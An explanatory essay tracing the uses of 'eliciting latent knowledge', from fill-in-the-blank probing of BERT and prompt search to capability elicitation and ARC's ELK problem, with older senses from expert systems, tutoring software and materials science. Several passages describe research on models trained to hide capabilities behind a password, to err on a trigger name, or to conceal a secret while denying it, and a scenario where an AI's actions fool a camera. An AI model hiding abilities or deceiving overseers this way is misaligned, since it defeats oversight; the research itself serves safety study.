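# "Latent knowledge" and "elicitation" in language-model research: the older meanings and the citing of the 2021 alignment report

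## Four meanings of eliciting latent knowledge

In language-model research, "eliciting latent knowledge" means getting a model to reveal information that it holds but does not show in its ordinary output. The phrase is also the title of a December 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group working on the safety of advanced AI. In that report, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train an AI system to say honestly what it knows when people have no way to check the answer. Researchers call this the ELK problem.

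By 2020 researchers were already "eliciting knowledge" from language models with fill-in-the-blank sentences, but they meant something much easier to test. More recently, people who evaluate AI models for dangerous abilities have used "elicit" for a practice of their own. All of these uses roughly fit the definition above, because "elicit" always means drawing out something that is already there rather than teaching something new. They differ in what counts as a model "holding" a piece of knowledge and in who can tell whether it was drawn out correctly.

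### Some basic terms

A language model is a neural network that, given some words, computes how likely each possible word is to come next or to fill a gap. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, which adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, until it predicts words well across a huge body of ordinary text. Fine-tuning adjusts the parameters further, using a smaller set of examples chosen for a particular task.

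A prompt is the text that a user gives to a trained model, and it doesn't change the model's parameters. In an example from the survey *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), a user finds the emotion in the post "I missed the bus today" by appending "I felt so ___" and seeing which word the model puts in the blank.

The contrast between prompting and fine-tuning matters for everything that follows. If a model gets an answer right after a mere change of wording, the answer was presumably in there somewhere. If it gets the answer right after fine-tuning, it may have had the knowledge all along or may have just acquired it, and the two can be hard to tell apart. (Prompts aren't entirely innocent either. A prompt that contains a French–English dictionary does not reveal that the model knows French.)

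Activations are the numbers that the network computes internally while it processes an input. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on those activations to predict something, such as whether a statement is true. A probe bypasses the model's output, but it has learned parameters of its own, so it can score well on knowledge that the model does not have. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) gives these false positives as a reason to prefer prompts.

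The word "probe" can be confusing because the fill-in-the-blank literature also uses it for a set of test questions. "Factual probing" in that sense means testing what facts a model has stored by asking it to complete statements whose answers the tester knows. It doesn't require using a classifier or examining the model's activations.

### Four problems, from a birthplace to a camera

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, had pretrained models complete sentences such as "Dante was born in ___". Each model ranked a fixed list of about 21,000 words as candidates for the blank, and the researchers checked how high the right word, in this case Florence, ranked. They took the facts from existing collections such as Wikidata, so they had the right answers before they ran the test. They counted a model as knowing a fact if it successfully predicted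 the missing word in a sentence expressing that fact. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) credits their test set, LAMA, as the first to use blanks in this way to judge language models as stores of facts, and notes that newer tests tend to ask plain questions instead.

When a model answers wrongly, it may lack the fact, or the question may have been badly worded. *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) examined the second possibility. A model might have learned Barack Obama's birthplace from a sentence such as "The birth place of Barack Obama is Honolulu, Hawaii" and still fail to complete "Barack Obama was born in ___" correctly.

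To fix this, they searched for better wordings automatically. They collected candidates from Wikipedia sentences that mention both halves of a known fact, and made more by translating a wording into another language and back. They then tested each candidate on facts with known answers and kept the best ones. They wanted prompts that would "most effectively elicit any knowledge contained in the LM itself", a phrase that happens to closely resemble the later ARC title.

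*AutoPrompt*, whose subtitle begins "Eliciting Knowledge from Language Models", extended the search to wordings that no person would choose. One of its best prompts for judging film reviews adds "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" after the review. Shin and colleagues also used the word "knowledge" more broadly, applying it to a model's ability to tell praise from complaint or to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Neither ability is a fact about the world in the way that Dante's birthplace is.

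Suppose a model fails to write a working program, then succeeds after someone fine-tunes it on a few good solutions to other problems. It may or may not have had the ability before. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to do badly unless the prompt contained a password, so they knew the ability was there. They found that a handful of good demonstrations was often enough to restore it.

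They also gave three informal definitions. A model *exhibits* a capability if it produces good responses across a representative set of inputs. It *possesses* the capability if it would exhibit it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself supply the capability. The capability is *hidden* from a particular party, such as an auditor, if that party doesn't know which prompt would work. A capability can therefore be hidden from the auditor but not from whoever set the password.

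One meaning is capability elicitation, which uses prompts, fine-tuning or added tools to find the best performance a model can reach on a task that someone can score. An evaluator who tries one careless prompt and sees the model fail may declare a dangerous model safe. METR (2024), an organization that tests what AI models can do on their own, published guidelines for avoiding this, so that test scores reflect the full capabilities likely to be reachable after a plausible amount of further work on the model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines the term in nearly the same words, and sets the amount of work at what a motivated bad actor would put in. The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, describes a model's abilities as "latent" in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, so both "latent" and "elicitation" appear in this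 literature too.

The fourth meaning comes from a thought experiment by Christiano and colleagues. They imagine an AI system, the SmartVault, that guards a diamond by operating a building full of machinery too complicated for its owners to follow. A model in the system predicts what the security camera will show after any sequence of actions, and people choose among the sequences by looking at the predicted video. Some sequences would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine. The model could hardly have predicted that video correctly without somehow taking the swap or the tampering into account, so in that sense it "knows" what happened. The ELK problem is to train the model to report this knowledge.

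The question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" is no harder to understand than a question about Dante, but the people asking it have only the video as evidence.

### Who can check the answer?

One test separates these uses better than any definition of "latent" or "knowledge", and it is to ask who can check the answer.

In factual probing, the tester has an answer key. Prompt search relies on the key even more, because researchers use some known answers to choose the prompt's wording and others to grade it. In capability elicitation there may be no key, since a program, for example, can be correct in many ways, but the tester can run it to see whether it works. In an example protocol that accompanied METR's guidelines (2024), evaluators improve the model on one set of tasks and then score each run on another.

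The ELK problem concerns situations where nobody can check the model's answers. Christiano and colleagues attach a *reporter* to the model, an extra part that learns to answer questions about what the model has inferred. The obvious plan is to train the reporter on situations simple enough that people are sure what happened, and hope that it stays honest in harder ones. A reporter trained this way could be a *direct translator*, which answers from what the model has inferred about the room, or a *human simulator*, which answers as a person who had seen the same video would. When people can see what happened, both give the same answers and so get the same score. They give different answers only when the video is misleading, and in those cases there are no reliable labels to train on or test against.

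So a good score on checkable questions doesn't show which reporter one has, though a bad score would be grounds for rejecting the reporter. This is very odd by the standards of the other three literatures, where the goal is a good score on held-out questions.

The four meanings also differ on what counts as a model having knowledge. On the definition by Petroni and colleagues, a model that fills the blank wrongly doesn't know the fact, so strictly speaking no knowledge is latent. But they call their results a lower bound, since another wording might have done better. Jiang and colleagues start from the view that a model may know a fact that a given prompt fails to retrieve. METR's target is wider still, because it includes what a model could do after some additional training, which stretches the idea of an ability that is "already there". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*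 says there is no clear boundary on how much elicitation to do, as one can always improve the model a bit more. In the ELK problem, the evidence that a model knows a fact is that its predictions depend on that fact, whether or not any known prompt gets the model to state it.

| Meaning | What is hidden | From whom | How success is measured | Founding text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of stored facts | Whether the model has stored a given fact | A tester who knows the fact | Share of blanks filled with the known answer | Petroni and colleagues |
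| Prompt search | Facts that a poor wording fails to bring out | A tester using that wording | Share of known answers recovered, on facts not used in the search | Jiang and colleagues |
| Capability elicitation | Skill that the model does not exhibit by default | An evaluator who has not found the right prompt or training | Score on tasks | No single origin; METR gives an early full procedure |
| The ELK problem | What the model has inferred about events off camera | Everyone, including the people who train it | No direct measure on the questions that matter | Christiano and colleagues |

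### Where the lines blur

Prompt search and capability elicitation share some methods. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company safety policy that counts "prompt optimization" as capability elicitation, along with fine-tuning and tools. This overlap seems harmless, since the result can be scored in both cases.

Capability elicitation resembles the ELK problem when people can neither demonstrate nor recognize a good answer. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable without good demonstrations, which could be lacking once a model's hidden skills exceed those of the people demonstrating. They found that training by trial and error can often make up for this, but it needs someone who can recognize a good answer. Without that person as well, the evaluator of a coding model is in much the same position as the owner of the diamond.

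Experiments on the ELK problem are the most likely source of confusion, because they have to use questions with known answers. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) explain that there would be no ground truth for measuring progress on questions that human experts can't answer. So they fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They trained probes only on easy questions without "Bob" and tested them on hard questions with "Bob" in the prompt. Their best method closed about 75 percent of the gap between untruthful and truthful answers.

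That figure is somewhat encouraging, but they could compute it only because they had the answer key and had withheld the relevant part from the probe. I think the way to classify such a paper is by the situation its experiment stands in for.

Two papers are harder to classify. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a model to describe a secret word without stating it, and then tried to extract the word. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), they trained models to act on a fact, such as the user being female, while denying that they knew it. A model that conceals something is close to what worries ARC, but here the experimenters planted the secret, so they can check any guess immediately.

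*MechELK* (2026) conflates the meanings more thoroughly. It defines latent knowledge as factual and reasoning knowledge that a model's output does not faithfully reflect, which would include a simple fact such as Dante's birthplace, and it presents its method as a way to help detect deceptive AI. Its main result is that the method identifies latent knowledge in 78.3 percent of cases where the output is "incorrect or evasive", but judging an output incorrect requires knowing the correct answer.

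None of this makes a paper's results wrong, and nobody owns a phrase made of ordinary words. But a citation tells readers where to look for a claim, a method or a term. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites the 2021 report for the ELK problem and restates the difference between a direct translator and a human simulator, both of which are in the report. A paper that cited the report for fill-in-the-blank tests, prompt search or getting the best score out of a model would send readers to the wrong place. Do papers on those subjects cite the 2021 report, and if so, how did that happen?

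## How the words were used before language models

Both parts of the ARC report's title were in print long before 2021. People who built expert systems in the 1980s regularly spoke of "eliciting" knowledge, and by the end of the decade there was enough work on it for a survey, Hoffman's *A survey of methods for eliciting the knowledge of experts* (1989). By 2014, "latent knowledge estimation" was the standard name among researchers on educational software for working out what a student has learned. In 2019, materials scientists used "latent knowledge" in the title of a paper in *Nature*. These groups meant different things by the words and checked their results in different ways.

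### Getting the rules out of an expert

An expert system is a program that does part of a specialist's job by applying the rules the specialist would apply, typically of the form "if this is so, do that". "Knowledge engineers" had to find out what the rules were before anyone could write the program, and they called this work knowledge elicitation. It was slow and difficult enough to be called a "bottleneck", and *Eliciting Expertise*, a later review of the field, concludes that acquiring knowledge from experts "remains an art as much as a science".

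Eliciting expert knowledge is difficult because experts know more than they can readily say. A mechanic may hear that an engine is about to fail and be unable to explain what she heard. Asking her directly can make things worse, because an engineer who needs if-then rules tends to ask for them, and a helpful expert will supply some whether or not they describe how she works.

Knowledge engineers therefore developed less direct methods. *Eliciting knowledge from experts* (Hoffman et al., 1995) sorts the techniques into three groups: analyzing experts' usual tasks, interviewing the experts, and giving them contrived tasks that reveal their reasoning even when they are not asked about it.

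Think-aloud protocols stay close to the expert's normal work. The expert solves a problem while saying whatever she is thinking, and the engineer records her and later searches the transcript for rules. The method was common enough to have a book-length practical guide, *The Think Aloud Method* (van Someren, Barnard and Sandberg, 1994), which includes a section on building knowledge-based systems.

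Sorting tasks are more contrived. The engineer writes the names of things in the expert's field on cards and asks her to put them into groups. She chooses how to group them, which shows which differences matter to her. *Knowledge Elicitation Tool Classification* lists card sorting as an indirect method for this reason. It also lists "twenty questions" as an indirect method, in which the expert has to ask the engineer for the facts she needs to solve a problem and so shows what information she uses.

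*Comparing knowledge elicitation techniques* describes eliciting an expert's knowledge for a system that chooses special lights for inspection tasks. The researchers questioned a lighting expert in a structured interview, played twenty questions with her and had her sort cards showing lighting solutions. Two knowledge engineers separately extracted rules from the transcripts of the first two sessions and settled their disagreements by discussion. They agreed slightly more often about the interview than about twenty questions. The card sort produced fewer rules than either other technique. A smaller share of the rules from twenty questions could go into the working system.

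The researchers then mailed the agreed rules to the expert, who marked whether she agreed, disagreed or wanted a change. The techniques did about equally well on this check. Two engineers could read the same transcript and find different rules in it, which is a little worrying because some of the "elicited" knowledge must then have come from the engineer's interpretation.

A larger comparison, *The efficacy of knowledge elicitation techniques* (1990), tested four techniques, with eight experts in each of two subject areas. Thinking aloud was the least efficient, despite its popularity. The researchers also tried elicitation on non-experts as a control. If a technique produces plausible rules from someone who knows nothing about the subject, then plausible rules from an expert are weak evidence that it has drawn out her expertise.

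Expert elicitation is unusual in that the main person checking the answer is the expert whose knowledge was hidden. This works to the extent that experts can recognize a correct statement of a rule they could not have produced on demand. They can be wrong about their own reasoning, but the engineer can also run the finished system and see whether its choices are good.

### Asking experts for probabilities

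Statisticians and decision analysts use "elicitation" to mean asking an expert how likely something is, usually because there is too little data to estimate it otherwise. An engineer might say that a new valve has a 5 percent chance of failing within a year, and the analyst would enter that number into a calculation. A knowledge engineer would instead ask the same person how she decides that a valve needs replacing.

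The answers also go wrong in different ways. A rule may be incomplete, or may differ from the one the expert follows. A probability may be overconfident, but the outcome for a single valve can't show this, because events with a 5 percent chance do sometimes happen. Checking requires comparing many such judgments with how often the events occur. It is also less clear that there was a probability to draw out, because the engineer may never have had a figure in mind until asked for one, in which case the question helped to create the answer.

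"Elicitation" was already a broad label by the early 1980s. The National Research Council's *Eliciting Expert Judgment* (1983), a chapter in an American report on research needs in human factors, gathered "elicitation issues" from many kinds of project, partly so that each system designer would not have to start from scratch. The projects all relied on experts in some subject.

### A student's unseen mastery

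In educational software, "latent knowledge" means a student's mastery of particular skills, which a tutoring program can't observe directly. The program estimates that mastery from her pattern of right and wrong answers to exercises, then uses the estimate to decide when she can move on. This has little to do with drawing knowledge out of the student. Baker and Siemens (2014), in *Educational Data Mining and Learning Analytics*, call the process "latent knowledge estimation."

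"Latent" has its statistical sense here, which Baker and Siemens explain elsewhere in the chapter as "not directly observable". The student's answers are imperfect evidence of what she knows, because students sometimes guess correctly and sometimes make mistakes on things they know. She isn't concealing anything, and she may be showing all she knows.

The best-known method is Bayesian knowledge tracing. Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto (2000), in *Modeling Student Knowledge*, set it out in full. The tutor treats each skill as either learned or unlearned, assumes that students don't forget, and uses four probabilities:

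- L, the probability that the student has learned the skill, which needs a starting value
- T, the probability that she learns it at any one opportunity to use it, if she hasn't already
- G, the probability that she guesses correctly without having learned it
- S, the probability that she slips and makes a mistake despite having learned it

After each answer the tutor first revises its estimate of whether she had already learned the skill, using Bayes' theorem:

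- after a right answer, revised L = L(1 − S) / [L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G]
- after a wrong answer, revised L = LS / [LS + (1 − L)(1 − G)]

It then allows for the chance that the exercise itself taught her something:

- new L = revised L + (1 − revised L) × T

The teaching notes *KT Learning Lab 1* work through an example with L = 0.4, T = 0.1, G = 0.2 and S = 0.3. The student gets the first exercise wrong. The probability that she had already learned the skill is 0.4 × 0.3 divided by (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.8), or 0.12/0.60, which is 0.20. Allowing for the chance that she learned it from the exercise raises this to 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.1 = 0.28. She gets the next exercise right, and the same two steps give about 0.58 and then 0.62. The estimate ends higher than it began, partly because the method includes an assumption that students learn from practice, which sets it apart from elicitation.

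There is no direct record of mastery to check the estimate against, so researchers test how well it predicts further answers. Corbett and Anderson (1992), in *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor*, followed 25 students through a Lisp programming course. The tutor set extra exercises until it estimated a probability of at least 0.95 that the student knew each rule in a section. Students did an average of 23 extra exercises on top of 40 required ones. Across 203 steps in the required exercises, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.71, compared with 0.47 in an earlier assessment.

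Students who needed more exercises to reach the tutor's standard for mastery did worse on the final quiz, with a correlation of −0.44. If they had all mastered the material, the number of exercises shouldn't have mattered. Corbett and Anderson offered several explanations, including differences in study habits and the move to a different coding environment for the quiz. They also suggested that some students had learned rules that got them through the exercises but were not the rules the tutor recorded them as knowing. For instance, a student could handle simple lists in Lisp using her everyday idea of a list, then get stuck when lists contained other lists.

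This is similar to the problem with the reporter in ELK, but milder. In ELK, two different ways of answering earn the same score in training. A Lisp teacher can easily solve the milder problem by setting a question about nested lists and marking it.

### Predicting discoveries from old abstracts

In *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019) found latent knowledge in published text. They collected about 3.3 million scientific abstracts from 1922 to 2018 and kept the 1.5 million that a classifier labeled as relevant to inorganic materials. They then trained Word2vec, a small neural network that learns to predict which words appear near a given word, on these abstracts. Training gives each word an embedding, here a list of 200 numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar lists.

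Nobody programmed any chemistry into the network, but the five materials whose embeddings were closest to that of lithium cobalt oxide, a common battery material, were all battery materials of the same kind. Simple arithmetic on the embeddings also solved about half of the analogies tested, such as which word stands to one alloy as "ferromagnetic" stands to another.

The researchers then looked for new thermoelectrics, materials that can turn heat into electricity. They scored each material by the dot product of its embedding and the embedding of "thermoelectric", which is calculated by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. A high score means that the material is likely to appear in the same abstract as the word. Some high-scoring materials had never appeared in an abstract with it, and the researchers treated these as predictions of new thermoelectrics. One such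 compound often appeared near "chalcogenide", "band gap" and "optoelectronic", which are common terms in writing about thermoelectrics, so the network could link the compound to thermoelectrics without any abstract stating the connection.

They checked the predictions in three ways. The first used existing physics calculations for 7,663 compounds that the abstracts had never linked to thermoelectrics. The ten highest-ranked compounds had an average calculated power factor (one ingredient of thermoelectric performance) 3.6 times the average for all 7,663 and 2.4 times the average for known thermoelectrics. The second check compared the ranking with laboratory measurements for 83 materials. The ranking had a 59 percent rank correlation with measured power factor, compared with 31 percent for the physics calculations.

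For the third check, the researchers built 18 collections of abstracts, each containing only those from before a cutoff year between 2001 and 2018, and trained a separate set of embeddings on each. They then checked whether later papers reported the top 50 predictions from each collection as thermoelectrics. On average, the predicted materials were eight times as likely as a randomly chosen unstudied material to be studied as thermoelectrics within the next five years. They were three times as likely as a random material with a band gap, an electronic property that most thermoelectrics have. One of the top five predictions from abstracts published before 2009 was a copper–gallium–tellurium compound that was first reported as a thermoelectric in 2012 and is now among the best known thermoelectrics.

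The eightfold figure counts materials that scientists later studied, whether or not they worked, so a network trained on the literature may partly be predicting what researchers will study next. The first two checks help here because they concern physical performance, though the second covers only 83 materials. The researchers also searched the literature and found that 48 of the first 150 predictions from the full collection had already been studied, in papers that the collection lacked. This is good evidence that the method finds plausible thermoelectrics, but it also means that some materials were labelled "unstudied" only because the collection was missing the relevant papers.

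Tshitoyan and colleagues wrote of latent knowledge "not directly accessible to human scientists", and a post of the same title on a Springer Nature site described it as "previously unknown to the research community". This is a stronger claim than any in the expert-systems literature, where at least one person had the knowledge. Here the knowledge is spread over many abstracts, and perhaps nobody had put it together. Anubhav Jain, one of the researchers, was more modest when he told Berkeley Lab that the method could be used to find things that people "should study but haven't studied so far". Under either description, the predictions can be checked against papers published some years later.

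### Who took the words from whom?

The dates show that anyone writing about language models in 2020 or 2021 could have met these words in earlier work, but not that anyone did. Two groups could easily combine such ordinary words without having heard of each other.

Citations give firmer evidence, and in education they clearly connect later methods to earlier ones. Baker and Siemens cite a 1995 article by Corbett and Anderson for Bayesian knowledge tracing. Corbett and colleagues describe their calculation as a variation on one that Richard Atkinson published in 1972. These citations trace the history of the method but not of the term "latent knowledge", since Corbett and Anderson called their work "knowledge tracing".

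The 41 references in the materials paper by Tshitoyan and colleagues include nothing on student modeling or expert systems, so they seem to have coined "latent knowledge" independently, although one of them could still have heard the phrase somewhere. Similarly, the fact that researchers later wrote of "latent knowledge estimation" in language models doesn't show that they borrowed the name from the educational method. Christiano and colleagues listed their own forerunners in the 2021 report, and that list is better evidence of what they drew on than any resemblance in wording.

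## Experiments on factual recall and prompt search

Factual probing uses questions with known answers, so researchers can measure how much a score depends on the prompt. Several groups did this between 2019 and 2021, and the best score on one widely used test rose from about 31 percent to about 51 percent without any change to the model. Most of the groups took the rise to mean that the model held more factual knowledge than earlier scores had shown. One group then showed that some of the rise came from the facts used to train the prompts.

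Most of these experiments used BERT, which Google released in 2018. The base version has 110 million parameters and the large version has 340 million. Google trained both on English Wikipedia and a collection of books. The dispute over what BERT's scores measured still matters, although the scores themselves are outdated.

### From a fact to a score

The test is LAMA, a set of fill-in-the-blank sentences that Petroni and colleagues compiled in 2019. Its largest part contains about 34,000 facts from Wikidata, covering 41 relations with up to 1,000 facts per relation. Each fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). Smaller parts cover births and deaths, common-sense statements such as "Ravens can fly", and 305 quiz-like questions that the researchers rewrote as sentences with blanks.

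The test works as follows:

1. A person writes one sentence for each relation, with a slot for the subject and a slot for the object, such as "[S] was born in [O]".
2. The tester fills in the subject and leaves the object blank.
3. The model gives every word on the fixed list a probability of filling the blank.
4. The tester removes any other correct answers from the ranking, since a country, for example, may border several others.
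5. The model scores 1 if the right word ranks first and 0 if it doesn't. The tester averages these scores within each relation and then across relations.

Only answers that the models treat as a single unit of text can be on the list, which rules out most longer names.

For example, given "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ___", BERT-large ranked Rome first and the composer's actual birthplace, Florence, second, each with a log probability of −1.8. Naples followed at −1.9, Milan at −2.4 and Bologna at −2.5. If these are natural logarithms, Rome and Florence each got about 17 percent, Naples 15, Milan 9 and Bologna 8. Because Florence was not first, the model scored 0 for this fact, but it would have scored 1 on a looser measure that accepts the correct answer anywhere in the top ten.

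It's hard to tell from this result what BERT had learned. It gave five Italian cities similar probabilities, which looks like a guess based on an Italian name. If Florence had been slightly more probable than Rome, the answer would have counted as correct, even though it would probably have been the same guess.

Scoring can also be too harsh. BERT completed "English bulldog is a subclass of ___" with "dogs", but the expected answer was "dog". It gave the Australian politician Gordon Scholes's party as "Labour", but the party spells its name "Labor". Both answers scored 0.

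On the Wikidata facts, BERT-base scored 31.1 percent and BERT-large 32.3 percent. BERT put the right word in its top ten for around 60 percent of the facts. Always guessing the most common answer for each relation would have scored 22.0 percent. A system that extracted facts from Wikipedia sentences known to state them scored 33.8 percent, with generous help in matching names. BERT-large did best on one-to-one relations such as capitals, at 74.5 percent, but got only 1.4 percent of birth dates right.

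Petroni and colleagues were impressed by BERT but cautioned that it might have learned which words tend to occur together without understanding the sentences that stated the facts.

### Why a score became a lower bound

Petroni and colleagues called their scores a lower bound because they had written only one sentence for each relation, and other sentences sometimes scored higher. They compared this to a database that stores employment under "works-for" and returns nothing for the query "is-working-for".

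This reasoning doesn't count a wrong answer against the model, because the wording of the prompt may have caused the error, but it assumes that a right answer came from a stored fact. The argument for discounting wrong answers is convincing. The argument for crediting right ones is weaker when always giving the most common answer scores 22 percent.

The lower-bound reading also made prompt search look like a way of measuring knowledge. If any prompt's score is a lower bound, a higher-scoring prompt gives a tighter bound, so researchers should keep looking for better prompts.

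### Mined and paraphrased prompts

Jiang and colleagues made prompts from Wikipedia sentences by taking the words between two names, so "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" gives "x was born in y". This doesn't work for "The capital of France is Paris", because the important word, "capital", comes before both names. For such sentences they used a grammatical analysis to find the shortest chain of words linking the names, which gives "capital of x is y". To paraphrase a prompt, they translated it into German in seven ways and translated each of those back in seven ways. They then ranked the 49 results by the probability of the round-trip translation.

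They then scored up to 40 candidate prompts for each relation on a set of Wikidata facts, about 950 per relation, none of which appeared in the test. Using the best single prompt for each relation raised BERT-base's accuracy from 31.1 to 34.1 percent.

Next they combined prompts, because a model may have met different facts in different wordings. For each possible answer y to a question about x, they computed

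score(y) = w₁ log P(y | x, prompt 1) + w₂ log P(y | x, prompt 2) + …

and used the training facts to find the weights w that made the correct answers most probable. This raised the score to 39.6 percent.

Some changes in wording produced large gains. Replacing "x is affiliated with the y religion" with "x who converted to y" improved accuracy on that relation by 60 percentage points. Changing "plays in" to "plays at" in the sentence about sports positions added 23 points. These examples support the claim that Petroni and colleagues' sentences had missed facts BERT had learned, since changing "in" to "at" would not have taught it anything about football.

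Jiang and colleagues said they were drawing out "knowledge contained in" the model, and that their prompts gave a tighter lower bound on it. But they also noticed that the test was badly skewed. More than half of the answers for "native language", for instance, were French. They therefore calculated a second score that gives each distinct answer equal weight, so that always guessing the most common answer scores only 2.2 percent. On this measure, their best combination of prompts raised BERT-base from 22.8 to 26.6 percent, a gain of 3.8 points compared with 8.5 on the original score. Much of the original gain must therefore have come from common answers.

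### From odd words to no words

Jiang and colleagues had briefly tried a more direct search, using gradients to find the prompt that made correct answers most probable. They found that it was unstable and often produced unnatural English. In *AutoPrompt*, Shin and colleagues made a gradient-based search work by accepting the unnatural English.

Their prompt for a relation consists of the subject, five or seven "trigger" words and the blank. The triggers start as placeholders. At each step the program calculates how a small change to one trigger's embedding would affect the log probability of the correct answers. It uses the result to estimate the benefit of each possible replacement word w:

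estimated gain from w = (embedding of w) · (gradient of the log probability)

The program runs the model with each of the most promising words and keeps the one that works best. After many steps, it returns the prompt that did best on facts set aside for comparing prompts. Shin and colleagues used up to 1,000 facts per relation for the whole process, none of them from the test.

With BERT-base, AutoPrompt scored 43.3 percent using only one prompt per relation, more than Jiang and colleagues scored by combining prompts. For musical genre, the hand-written prompt "X plays Y music" scored less than 1 percent, while AutoPrompt scored 55 percent. One of AutoPrompt's prompts put "fireplacemade antique son alto" between the musician's name and the blank.

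Shin and colleagues concluded that BERT "contains more factual knowledge than previously estimated". To prevent what they called "cheating", they had excluded proper nouns and the answers to the training facts from the triggers. They admitted that on unbalanced data their prompts often just made the most common answer more likely.

The next step was to build prompts from numbers instead of words. A model first converts each word of a prompt into a list of numbers, so a researcher can supply the numbers directly, whether or not they match a real word. Qin and Eisner (2021), in *Learning How to Ask*, called the results "soft prompts". Their example was "___ performed until his death in ___", which might work for the singer Cab Calloway but is a poor fit for the painter Mary Cassatt. Adjusting the numbers for "performed" and "his" could make the prompt less specific to male performers.

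Qin and Eisner started with several prompts for each relation and left BERT unchanged. They used gradient descent to adjust both the vectors in the prompts and the weight given to each prompt, minimizing

−log [w₁ P(y | x, prompt 1) + w₂ P(y | x, prompt 2) + …]

summed over the training facts. With Jiang and colleagues' mined prompts as the starting point, BERT-base reached 50.7 percent. In a comparison using BERT-large, adjusting only the weights raised the score from 39.4 to 40.0 percent, while adjusting only the vectors raised it to 50.7, so nearly all of the benefit came from the vectors.

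Qin and Eisner also tried prompts that started as random vectors. These scored less than 1 percent before training and 48.1 percent afterwards. They wrote that researchers had underestimated the "implicit factual knowledge" in language models and that it was "cheap to elicit".

The results can also be read less favorably, because a prompt that starts as random numbers must get everything useful in it from the training facts. It has to learn at least which relation the question is about, and it could easily learn more. Qin and Eisner knew that training and test facts shared many answers, with as few as six distinct answers for some relations. They ran a harder version in which the two sets had no answers in common and found that soft prompts "still yield some benefits".

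### Recalling facts or learning them?

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, developed a similar method, OptiPrompt, which learns one prompt of five or ten vectors for each relation, or starts from the vectors for a hand-written sentence. It scored 48.6 percent on BERT-base, compared with 42.2 percent for AutoPrompt when they reran it. They then asked whether OptiPrompt's scores could be trusted, and whether the 6.4-point difference meant that BERT knew that many more of the facts.

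The prompt-search papers had all kept their training facts out of the test. This seems safe if facts about different people are unrelated. Training a prompt on the fact that Dante was born in Florence should then give it no information about where John Donne was born.

Zhong and colleagues checked this assumption by trying to predict the test answers from the training facts without a language model, and found that facts about other subjects were quite informative. Always giving the most common training answer for a relation scored 17.3 percent. A simple classifier that also used the words in the subject's name scored 24.6 percent. It scored 59.6 percent on the relation "member of", largely by learning that anything with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA. It scored 62.0 percent on "manufacturer", since names like Chevrolet Impala and BMW M Coupe include the manufacturer.

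That showed only that there were patterns to learn. To find out whether prompts could learn them, Zhong and colleagues trained prompts on two damaged versions of BERT:

- In the *random model*, they replaced all of BERT's parameters with random numbers. This model had never read anything, so any correct answer had to come from training the prompt. AutoPrompt got nothing right, but OptiPrompt still found prompts that produced correct answers.
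- In the *random embeddings* version, they replaced only the numbers that stand for words, which makes the prompt easier to train. Both methods now got some answers right.

Most of these successes came from always giving the most common answer, but OptiPrompt also got some answers right that this strategy would have missed. When Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned the damaged models themselves, accuracy was even higher, so the prompts had not captured every available pattern.

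Prompts for the undamaged BERT relied on common answers too. AutoPrompt's prompt for the relation "position held" was "explorers voting municipal → consecrated", and it made BERT answer "bishop" for every person in the test. The ban on using answers as triggers evidently didn't prevent this. Jiang and colleagues' paraphrased prompts had a milder form of the problem. Their top prompts for a person's occupation included phrases containing "and actors" and "and player", which hint at some of the most common occupations in Wikidata.

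Zhong and colleagues then divided the test in two. They called a fact "easy" if the simple classifier or either of the fine-tuned damaged models could predict it, and "hard" if none of them could. About 10,500 facts were easy and 23,500 hard. BERT-base scored as follows, in percent:

| Prompt | Hard facts | Easy facts | All facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 24.3 | 41.5 | 31.1 |
| Paraphrased, best single prompt | 25.6 | 47.0 | 34.1 |
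| AutoPrompt | 26.7 | 68.2 | 42.2 |
| OptiPrompt | 33.0 | 75.6 | 48.6 |

Compared with the hand-written sentences, AutoPrompt gained almost 27 points on the easy facts and only 2.4 on the hard ones. Most of its apparent success therefore came on facts that were predictable without BERT's knowledge. OptiPrompt gained 34 points on the easy facts and 8.7 on the hard ones. The 8.7-point gain is the best evidence from this period that a trained prompt can recover facts that an ordinary sentence misses, and it is about half the size of OptiPrompt's overall gain of 17.5 points.

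The split doesn't cleanly separate learned facts from recalled ones. BERT may well have stored many of the easy facts too, since the hand-written sentences, which nobody had trained, got 41.5 percent of them right. A hard fact is only one that three particular models failed to predict. One hard fact was that Francis Hagerup, a Norwegian politician, worked in Oslo. AutoPrompt answered Copenhagen and OptiPrompt answered Oslo. OptiPrompt may have recovered a fact BERT had stored about Hagerup, or BERT may have given Norway's capital because the name is Norwegian. Zhong and colleagues said they couldn't tell from their analysis which strategy produced a particular answer.

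The same doubt applies to hand-written sentences. Zhong and colleagues also reported scores on a version of LAMA that leaves out questions whose answers can be guessed from the names in them. Hand-written sentences scored 21.8 percent on this version, slightly below the 23.8 percent for always guessing the most common answer.

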